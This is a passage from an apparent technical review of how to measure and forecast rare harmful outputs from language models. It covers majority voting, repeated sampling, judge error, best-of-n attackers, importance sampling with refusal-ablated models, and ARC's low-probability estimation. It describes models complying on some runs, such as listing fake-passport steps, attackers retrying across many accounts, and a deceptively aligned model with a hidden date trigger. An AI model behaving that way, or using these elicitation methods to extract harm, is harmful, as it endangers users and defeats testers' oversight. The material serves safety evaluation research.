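Tieman and Markou attribute the improvement under majority voting to the diverse models' wrong answers matching less often, so that fewer wrong majorities formed. This may not help against harm. If a program sorts answers only into harmful and harmless, two different harmful answers still count as votes for the same side. The result then depends on how many models fail on the same query, and the evidence that diversity reduces that number is weaker. In the diverse groups, all five models were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions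 per 100, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.72.

### From wrong answers to harmful ones

None of these experiments measured how often several models give harmful answers to the same query. Knight and Leveson, Chen, and Tieman and Markou counted wrong outputs, and Kohli and Gorbett and colleagues counted wrong judgements about sentences and claims. Hu and Qu came closer by counting wrong safety labels, and Hossain and colleagues included preference pairs from a safety dataset. The consensus-sampling experiment with bad medical advice did measure harmful answers, but the researchers had deliberately trained the flaw into several of the models.

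The formulas apply to harm as well as to errors. If a system must deliver one of its models' answers, its harm rate can't be lower than the share of queries on which every model gives a harmful answer.

The measured rates are much less likely to carry over to harmful answers. Models may all fail a hard maths problem because none of them can solve it, but most models can refuse a dangerous request. It may therefore be very rare for every model to give a harmful answer to the same ordinary query. Attackers can make this more common by finding jailbreaks that work on many models. The results on wrong answers are probably a better guide to harms that are also factual mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose.

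A developer would struggle to confirm that models fail independently when harmful answers are rare. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to one query in 100,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on about one query in ten billion, but with a correlation of only 0.1, both will fail on about one in a million. A test of 100,000 queries would probably find no shared failures in either case. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low.

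## What appears when a model is asked the same question many times

A harmful answer that turns up once in several thousand samples will almost never appear in an ordinary safety test. To find such answers, researchers send a model the same request many times. The results help show how much of the risk a vote among several outputs could remove.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which also supplied their judge. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The researchers used no jailbreaks. Five open-weight models with safety training answered each request once under greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, which produced nearly 16 million samples in all. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that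 the judge rated harmful:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the number of requests rose from 1 to 56. In one sample, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to make a fake passport, but in another it warned that this is illegal and then listed the steps "for educational purposes".

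The right-hand column is an any-of-k rate with k = 10,000, so a request counts the same whether one sample was harmful or 9,000 were. Even if p(x), the chance that a single answer is harmful, is only one in 10,000, the request has a 63% chance of being counted. The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B is therefore a poor guide to how often a user who asks once would get a harmful answer. The two columns also differ in temperature, which may explain part of the rise.

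The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with more than 1,000 samples, it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen did.

Two invented models show how the number of samples can change which model looks worse. Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering harmfully each time it is asked, whatever the request. Model B answers 2% of requests harmfully every time and the rest safely every time. Someone who asks once is therefore 20 times more likely to get a harmful answer from B. With 21 samples per request, A's any-of-k rate (the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer) is slightly higher than B's. With 1,000 samples, A's rate is 63% and B's is still 2%, so an attacker who keeps asking would get harmful answers to more requests from A. Voting across samples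 would help only with A, because B's answers to a given request are either all harmful or all safe.

Voting can therefore still help a lot when the any-of-k rate is high. The table alone doesn't show how much it would help, because it doesn't distinguish a p(x) of one in 10,000 from one of 30%.

### How many of the harmful answers are real

With 10,000 samples per request, even a very accurate judge can make a harmless model look harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful answer has a 63% chance of being counted as harmful. If errors were spread evenly over the requests, a rate of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9%, and a rate of 13 in 100,000 would produce the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B.

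Studies that compare judges with people find much higher error rates. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on 730 answers labeled by humans. The best of them wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. In an audit for *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 flagged 35 of the 772 answers that a person considered safe and missed 4 of the 83 that the person considered unsafe.

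The StrongREJECT judge can't have been wrong 4% of the time on the answers Angell and colleagues collected, because it would then have flagged about 400 harmless answers to every request, and all five models would have scored 100%. It flagged none of Olmo's answers to 257 of the requests, about 2.6 million answers in total, so it evidently almost never mistakes a plain refusal for harm. Mistakes are more likely on answers that neither refuse nor help, such as vague or garbled ones, and heavy sampling produces more of those.

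The best evidence on such answers comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which people read 6,642 answers that the same judge had flagged at an equivalent cut-off. They rated many of these answers harmless, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful. Four of the five methods that produced the answers were jailbreaks, which can distort a model's wording, so the judge may do better on plain requests. Still, one flagged answer among thousands of samples is weak evidence that a model has given a harmful answer.

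Under any-of-k scoring, one false alarm from the judge is enough to count a request as harmful, but if a request has 50 harmful answers, the judge can miss 49 of them without changing the result. The any-of-k rates in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, except for requests with only one or two harmful answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This works if each successful request has only one flagged answer, but it overcorrects if most have several. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. If a quarter of flagged answers were truly harmful and the judge's errors were independent, a set of eight would include at least one harmful answer 90% of the time. But the judge may misread the same kind of answer to a request every time, and then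 all eight would be false alarms. Adding judges may not help either, because on several kinds of request the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When a model produces only a few flagged answers, the simplest remedy is for a person to read them.

A smaller experiment shows how much the result can depend on the test for harm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, with the original wording and a common default temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as successful if any of its answers passed the test for harm. All 50 succeeded when the test only looked for the absence of standard refusal phrases, but only half succeeded when a Qwen model also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. In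 the main benchmark, none of the 50 requests had succeeded by either measure without a jailbreak. Repeated sampling therefore revealed failures that the main benchmark had missed, but half of the apparent failures depended on a very crude definition of harm.

### Refusals that change between runs

Ten thousand samples per request are rarely affordable, but even five can reveal inconsistent refusals. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label:

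| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

A change from a refusal to a heavily hedged answer counts as a flip, so a flip need not involve serious harm. Across all 20 answers per prompt, the average flip rate was 24.9%. It fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as full compliance.

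Some flips came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these sets. It did so for only 1 of 643 such sets from Llama 3.1 8B. Judge noise therefore depends on which model's answers are being graded, and a developer can measure part of it by submitting the same text to the judge more than once.

A low average compliance rate can hide greater instability. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1 (3.0%), but labels also changed most often at that setting. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced less coherent answers there, in which case the drop wouldn't reflect better judgement about what to refuse.

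The instability was concentrated in certain topics. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, and the average rate of full compliance was 46%. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. For many copyright requests, the chance of a harmful answer may be close to one half, where a vote makes little difference.

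Five samples are also too few to find most of the rare harm that Angell and colleagues were looking for. If p(x) is 1%, five samples contain a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

### How scoring hides the tail

Suppose 3 of 10 samples for a request are harmful. A majority label calls the request safe, and the mean gives a harm rate of 30%. If 30% is the true p(x), a new batch of ten will contain at least one harmful answer 97% of the time. All three results are correct, but they answer different questions:

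| Chance that one sample is harmful | Most likely majority label | Mean | Any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Safe | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3% | Safe | 3% | 26% |
| 30% | Safe | 30% | 97% |
| 60% | Harmful | 60% | 99.99% |

The majority label is the same in the first three rows, even though the mean differs by a factor of 300.

The mean gives the right harm rate for people who ask once, but it doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. It is 30% if every request has a 30% chance of producing harm, and also if 30% of requests always produce harm and the rest never do. The any-of-10 rate differs between these cases, at 97% in the first and 30% in the second. A developer who wants to know whether voting will help therefore needs the results for each request, or at least both the mean and an any-of-k rate.

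Larsen measures the reliability of a single sample by comparing it with the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer disagreed with the majority label of all 20 answers 7.5% of the time. When answers were compared with the majority of five at the same temperature, the disagreement rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. Larsen calls these disagreements misclassifications and recommends at least three samples per prompt to reach 95% agreement.

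Comparing each answer with the majority label is a sensible way to find out what a model usually does, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies 3 times, the majority label is "refuse", and the three compliant answers count as misleading samples, even though they are the ones a safety test needs to find. Three samples would agree well with the majority label, but a tester would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer if its probability, p(x), is 1%.

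The same issue arises with ordinary accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row.

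Subtracting that result from 100% gives an any-of-16 rate for mistakes, averaged over the groups. The result can also show how mistakes cluster. If every answer had the same 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The five models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on relatively few questions.

Asking a model again helps little when it gets the same questions wrong each time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. With four tries at the same question, it had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. Almost all of its failures were on questions it got wrong every time, so no vote over its own answers could fix them. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, the corresponding figures were 68.7%, 83.6% and 52.6%, so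 many more of its mistakes appeared in some runs but not others. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-answer measure came from questions that a model failed in all six recorded attempts, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

These results concern correctness, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the rates don't carry over to harmful answers. But if harmful answers followed the same pattern, a very good model's rare failures would mostly come from a few bad queries, and voting would remove few of them.

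### Attackers who try again

An attacker needs only one harmful answer, so the chance of success grows with every attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that tests that allow one or a few attempts underestimate this risk. Predicting success after very many attempts is a separate problem.

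If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Against a system that aggregates samples, p is replaced by the chance that the delivered answer is harmful. The table shows the average number of attempts needed against a single sample and three systems that draw five samples per attempt. The perfect detector always picks a harmless answer if there is one, and the system never abstains:

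| Chance that one sample is harmful | One sample | Majority of 5 | Best-of-5, perfect detector | Best-of-5, scorer prefers harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 100,000 | 10 billion | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 117 | 100,000 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 98 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 13 | 1.0 |

Aggregation is a strong defence against an attacker who relies on rare samples. If the attacker would otherwise need 100 attempts to get a harmful answer, a vote of five raises that to about 100,000, though the developer must generate five samples per answer instead of one. Voting gives almost no protection against a jailbreak that works 40% of the time, and it slightly helps the attacker at 60%. Attackers may also change the request between attempts, which can raise their chance of success, so attempt counts for an unchanged request are only a first estimate.

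Larsen found that when models comply at all, they often do so within a few attempts. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. For these combinations, the median number of attempts needed was 2, and 69% needed no more than 5 on average. A vote would help least with the requests that succeed this quickly. With only 20 answers per prompt, the test could hardly detect compliance rates far below 5%, so it missed most of the requests that would take an attacker hundreds or thousands of attempts.

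Extra attempts are less useful if the attacker can't recognise a good answer. Suppose that out of 10,000 samples, one contains working instructions and ten contain plausible instructions that don't work. The attacker has 11 candidates and may have no safe way to test them. This matters for something like a chemical synthesis, but much less for a scam email, which the attacker can judge by reading.

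Cutting the chance of success per attempt delays a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. A safeguard that reduces the chance from 1% to 0.05% raises the average number of attempts from 100 to 2,000. Its effect on the overall chance of success depends on how many attempts the attacker can make:

| Attempts allowed | 1% per attempt | 0.05% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.9% |
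| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 39% |
| 10,000 | effectively 100% | 99.3% |

The safeguard keeps almost all of its twentyfold benefit when attempts are limited to ten, but loses nearly all of it when 10,000 are allowed.

Two safeguards can also look equally good in a test with one attempt per request but perform very differently when requests are repeated. Suppose every request in the test produces harm unless a filter blocks it. One filter always blocks 95% of the requests and never blocks the other 5%. Another blocks each attempt at random with a probability of 95%. Both let through 5% of first attempts, but after 50 attempts per request, an attacker has succeeded on 5% of requests with the consistent filter and 92% with the random one. A defender is therefore better off when a filter's failures are concentrated on a few requests, provided that attackers can't easily find those requests.

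A limit on attempts has to apply to the attacker, not just to the account or conversation. Someone with 1,000 accounts and ten attempts on each can still make 10,000 attempts.

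## Estimating the chance of a harmful answer to one query

Sampling 10,000 answers to a query can reveal harmful answers that a single sample would miss. But even if all 10,000 are harmless, the chance of a harmful answer, p(x), could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a query that users send a million times would produce about 300 harmful answers.

### Counting harmless answers

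Suppose a model gives n harmless answers in a row. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

A hundred harmless answers support a rate below 3%, and 10,000 support a rate below 3 in 10,000. To support a rate below one in a million, a developer needs three million harmless answers to the same query. A single harmful answer among n samples raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million samples. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the bound for a test in which it finds none rises to 3.75/n.

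Measuring the rate of harmful answers takes far more samples than ruling out a rate that high. Estimating p(x), the chance of a harmful answer to query x, with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 harmful answers. If p(x) is one in a million, that takes about 100 million samples.

Software engineers did the same arithmetic decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail once in ten billion hours on average, so engineers would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, or about 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

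In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate the chance that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours. For a tester who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, this chance is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is 50% when t equals t₀. Similarly, after a million harmless answers, there is about a 50% chance of at least one harmful answer in the next million. The same assumptions give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the two approaches agree.

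A tester who is more confident before a test can be more confident after it, but little of that confidence comes from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the tester essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

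Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A developer could feasibly sample one query three million times. Doing the same for a thousand queries would take three billion samples, more than the number of prompts ChatGPT received in a day in July 2025. The developer would probably also have to repeat the test after changing the model. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about bug fixes, which can introduce new faults that only another long test would rule out.

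### Importance sampling

A developer can save samples by drawing them from a model that produces harm more often, then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and Q(y) the probability that a less safe version writes it. Angell and colleagues draw k answers from the less safe version and estimate

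p(x) ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the harmful answers.

The less safe version produces y with probability Q(y). We weight y by P(y)/Q(y), so its average contribution is P(y), the correct value.

Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a query. It gives answer A once in 10,000 samples and answer B once in 50,000, so p(x) is 0.00012. A less safe version gives A 20% of the time and B 10% of the time. Each A has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and each B has a weight of 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002. If 100 samples from the less safe version contain 23 As and 8 Bs, their weights add up to 0.0131. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.000131, which is within 10% of the true value. A hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 99% of the time.

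Plain sampling would need about 300,000 samples to match the typical accuracy of those 100. In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller because an answer has hundreds of tokens, and its weight is the product of one ratio per token. Small differences between the models compound, and a few answers with large weights can dominate the estimate.

Judge errors also distort the estimate more. In the example, the original model almost always refuses and the less safe version refuses 70% of the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 1.4. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 100 samples as harmful, the estimate would rise by 0.014, more than a hundred times the true rate.

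### Choosing the less safe version

The ideal version would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal p(x), so one sample would be enough. Building that model requires already knowing p(x), so Angell and colleagues look for an approximation.

The method starts by comparing the original model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference gives a "refusal direction", and removing part of it from the activity makes the model refuse less. The part removed must be large enough that harmful answers are no longer rare, but not so large that the model gives harmful answers the original would hardly ever write.

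Two further adjustments keep the less safe version close to the original. One mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. The other uses the less safe version only for the opening and the original for the rest, so only the opening affects the weight. To choose the settings, the researchers draw answers to 10% of the queries under many random combinations of settings. They keep the combination that gives the highest probability to harmful answers, counting each answer according to how likely the original model was to write it.

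Angell and colleagues compared 1,000 samples from the chosen version with 10,000 plain samples for each of the 313 requests in their main test, and the estimates generally agreed. Overall, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain a harmful answer only 5% of the time.

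The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, with 20 questions tested for each. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rare.

The main comparison leaves out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. Some estimates are much lower than that. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to check by sampling.

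Even an accurate estimate may apply only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst rewording. At the lower rate, a majority vote of five would practically never return a harmful answer, but at 28% it would return one 14% of the time.

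The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but plain sampling confirmed that wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. With 100 samples for each of 100 requests, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

### When the less safe version misses a kind of harm

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the less safe version can write every harmful answer that the original can. If it could not write B in the example, the estimate would approach 0.0001 instead of 0.00012 as the developer drew more samples, and the developer could not tell from the results that it was too low.

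A version that writes B very rarely causes a different problem. If it wrote B once in a million samples, a test of 100 samples would almost always miss B and give an estimate that was slightly too low. If B did appear, its weight would be 20 and the estimate would jump to 20%. The estimates would be right on average over many tests, even though almost every one of them would be wrong.

Mixing in the original model at each token rules out zero probabilities, but the probability of a whole answer can still become extremely small. It is safer to draw a tenth of the complete answers from the original model and replace Q(y) with 0.1 × P(y) + 0.9 × Q(y) when calculating the weights. No weight can then exceed 10. For harms that the less safe version misses, the test is roughly as good as plain sampling with a tenth as many samples.

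Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested what happens when the definition of harm widens after a developer has chosen the less safe version. They used a small model that writes children's stories and a classifier that scores toxicity. They tuned Angell and colleagues' method to find stories scoring at least 5. When they reused its samples to estimate how often stories scored at least 3, the estimate was 58% too low.

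This could easily happen with safety tests. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it give forbidden instructions more often, but there is no particular reason to expect more wrong drug doses. Angell and colleagues built separate steering directions for flattery and invented facts, and other harms would probably need their own.

Liu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a less safe version of the model. Suppose the original model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%. After a few words, 98 look like refusals and 2 look compliant. The method discards some of the refusals and copies the compliant openings until there are 50 of each. The compliant group still has a total weight of 2%, so each copy has a weight of 0.04%. The model continues all 100 answers, and the method regroups them at later checkpoints. Without this later regrouping, if five of the compliant copies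 ended up harmful, the estimate would be 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

The samples remain valid under a wider definition of harm because the original model writes every word. In the toxicity test, the best variants stayed within about 2% of the reference rate after the definition changed.

The researchers also compared their method with importance sampling on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 samples per run and averaging five runs:

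| Kind of harm | Rate in 10,000 plain samples | Error, importance sampling | Error, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

These results are weaker evidence against importance sampling than they look. For the first two kinds of harm, the version meant to be less safe gave harmful answers less often than the original model, so the search had evidently found a poor version. Harm was also common enough for plain sampling to work well. At a rate of 2.59%, 1,024 plain samples would contain about 27 harmful answers, giving a relative standard error of 19% for one run and 9% for the average of five. Neither method did better than that. For illegal goods, the reference rate is based on only 25 harmful answers.

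### Logit path extrapolation

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model. They blend it with the original in varying proportions, measure how often each blend gives harmful answers, and extrapolate the trend to the original model, rather than weighting individual answers.

The experiment used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with its refusal direction removed. For every token, it averaged the two models' logits, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the less safe version. At α = 0 only the less safe version writes the answer, and at α = 1 only the original does.

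The method starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers each time, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request. It then raises α back towards 1, the original model, drawing up to 100 answers per step, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends it to α = 1.

Suppose the blends comply 40%, 10% and 2.5% of the time at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of four at each step, so three more steps give about 0.04% for the original model, at α = 1.

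Small errors in the measured rates grow as the line is extended. With 100 samples at the last of these three points, a true rate of 2.5% could easily produce one compliant answer or four. The line would then predict 0.005% or 0.12%, a 25-fold difference. The real method takes smaller steps, so it usually has more points, which should reduce this error. But its stopping rule can push estimates up. A blend that complies 0.5% of the time is included in the fit only if at least one of its 100 answers complies, and its recorded rate is then at least 1%.

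Pernice and Aranguri report that the method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. They used a standard set of 200 requests and kept those that had produced no compliant answers in 100 samples. They then tested whether the estimates could separate requests that produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 samples from requests that produced none. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. It would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The reported reduction in samples therefore applies to finding risky requests, and the estimated rates could be less accurate.

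The method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used the fully altered model as the less safe version. Angell and colleagues tune their less safe version to stay closer to the original model, which should make the weights vary less.

Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in one pair of models, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If the rate in the example fell by a factor of eight instead of four at each of the last three steps, the prediction would be eight times too high. It would be more dangerous if the curve flattened near the original model, because the line would then underestimate the risk. Checking the last stretch of the line requires the many samples that the method is meant to avoid.

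### Estimating a risk without finding an example

Much of this work builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton studied a simpler problem, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so only the input is random. They estimated how often a small model would pick a particular token when inputs were drawn at random from a defined distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

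One approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the model produce the token, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. The other, activation extrapolation, used the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often it would reach a state that produces the token, even if none of those inputs had produced it.

One version of activation extrapolation splits the activity for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the token. This treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

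Importance sampling gave better estimates overall. This disappointed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where both researchers worked, because ARC hopes to estimate risks without finding examples of them. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter praised the research but called it "a negative result" for ARC's approach, and added that these were only the first experiments.

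ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives deceptive alignment as one reason for the approach. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If testers don't think of the trigger, they won't see the behaviour, and importance sampling will have no harmful answers to weight.

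Someone might be able to estimate the chance of a rare failure without finding an example of it. Suppose a program misbehaves only when a 40-bit cryptographic hash of its input equals one particular value. The hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, so finding an input that causes the failure could take about a trillion attempts. But anyone who reads the program can estimate the chance for a random input as 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. ARC hopes to make similar estimates by examining the inside of a neural network, which is much harder to read than a short program.

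Later experiments make the ranking of the methods less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that searching for inputs that produce the rarest tokens often finds none, which gives an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton used a scoring rule that cannot handle a zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer with a new model wouldn't have.

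Parulekar and Liu's own method also works with internal activity, moving step by step towards states that produce the token. In models with one and four layers, it was more accurate than the version that recombines parts, and in a model with two layers it was about equal. But recombining parts tends to overestimate rare risks, and it did better when the scoring rule penalized underestimates heavily. In a safety test, an estimate that is ten times too high will often do less harm than an estimate of zero.

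### Estimating harm after a vote

None of these studies estimated the harm rate of a vote or a best-of-n system, so we are inferring that their methods would apply to one. The main obstacle is that importance sampling needs the probability of each answer, which a model provides for its own samples but not for the answers a voting system delivers.

For a majority vote over samples from one model, the developer can estimate p(x) and use the voting formula instead of testing the vote directly. Three thousand harmless samples put p(x) below 0.001. The probability that a vote of five returns a harmful answer is then below about 10 × 0.001^3, or one in 100 million. Testing the voting system directly to the same level would take 300 million votes, or 1.5 billion samples.

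This shortcut works because samples for the same query are independent. It also assumes that the program sorting the answers makes no mistakes, whereas a direct test with a separate judge would include their effect. The formula also magnifies errors in p(x). If the true value is twice the estimate, a vote of five is about eight times as risky as calculated.

The shortcut may seem to conflict with Butler and Finelli, who argue that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a voted system from tests of its separate programs. They show that if three programs each fail with probability p, and engineers can't assume the failures are independent, the majority can fail with any probability from zero to about 3p. Engineers then have to test for joint failures at the target rate. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion.

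Three language models that answer one fixed query separately give independent samples. If their harm probabilities for that query are p₁, p₂ and p₃, a majority of the answers is harmful with probability p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃. The deployment harm rate is the average of this expression over queries. It can't be calculated from each model's average harm rate alone, because the models' harm probabilities may be correlated across queries.

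### Estimating harm after best-of-n

With best-of-n, the chance of a harmful answer also depends on how the scorer ranks harmful answers. Let F(y) be the share of the model's ordinary samples that score lower than answer y, which is the rank u from the earlier reward hacking calculation. If no two answers tie, then by the same formula, the chance of returning a harmful answer is n times the average of F(y)^(n−1) over all ordinary samples, where harmless answers count as zero.

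The table applies this to a query with p(x) = 0.001 and 16 samples, assuming that all harmful answers score at about the same level:

| Share of ordinary answers that score lower than the harmful ones | Chance that best-of-16 delivers harm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00005% |
| 83% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.33% |
| 99% | 1.4% |

Best-of-16 therefore reduces harm on this query if harmful answers score below roughly the 83rd percentile and increases it if they score above that.

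To use importance sampling with this formula, the developer samples from the less safe version, has the scorer rate each harmful answer, and multiplies the answer's usual weight by n × F(y)^(n−1). A few thousand ordinary samples from the original model are enough to estimate F(y) for moderate n. The developer should also choose a less safe version specifically for this estimate, because high-scoring harmful answers now matter most and a version that suits single samples might rarely write them.

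Some systems have a model read several drafts and write a new answer. A simple formula no longer connects the samples to the result, but the developer can calculate the joint probability of the drafts and the final answer. Angell and colleagues propose the same approach for models that reason before answering, though they did not test it. The weight covers both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. With several drafts, the weights multiply and vary widely. If weighting one draft cuts the effective number of samples to a third, weighting five independent drafts cuts it to 1/243.

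Logit path extrapolation needs no answer probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri suggest using it for any test that a system either passes or fails, such as whether a whole series of attacks produces a harmful answer. A developer could replace the original model with each blend, run the complete voting or best-of-n system, and extend the line from the results.

But a line that is straight for single samples will usually bend after a vote. In the earlier example, compliance rates of 40% and 10% become 31.7% and 0.86% after a vote of five. Extending a straight line through the rates after the vote gives about 4.5 in a billion for the original model, while extending the single-sample line first and then applying the voting formula gives 0.6 in a billion. So it is better to extrapolate p(x) whenever a formula connects it to the delivered answer, and to run the whole system only when no formula does.

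An outside tester has fewer options, because all the faster methods require control over the model's weights, its token probabilities or at least the way it continues partial answers. A commercial product that combines several samples internally may return only the final text. The tester can then do little more than count harmful answers, and needs three million final answers to a single query, all harmless, to support a harmful-answer rate below one in a million for that query.

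## Forecasting from a small test to large-scale use

A developer who has measured p(x) for a thousand queries still has to predict what will happen when people send a billion. Some of the new queries will be riskier than any in the test, and attackers will repeat each request more often than the testers did. Forecasting these two effects relies on opposite ends of the distribution of p(x). We need to know how high p(x) gets for the riskiest queries to forecast the first, and how many requests have a p(x) so low that repeated attempts still don't produce a harmful answer to forecast the second.

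### More queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the risk of the worst queries as follows:

1. Take a few hundred or a few thousand queries from the same source as the expected traffic and estimate p(x) for each.
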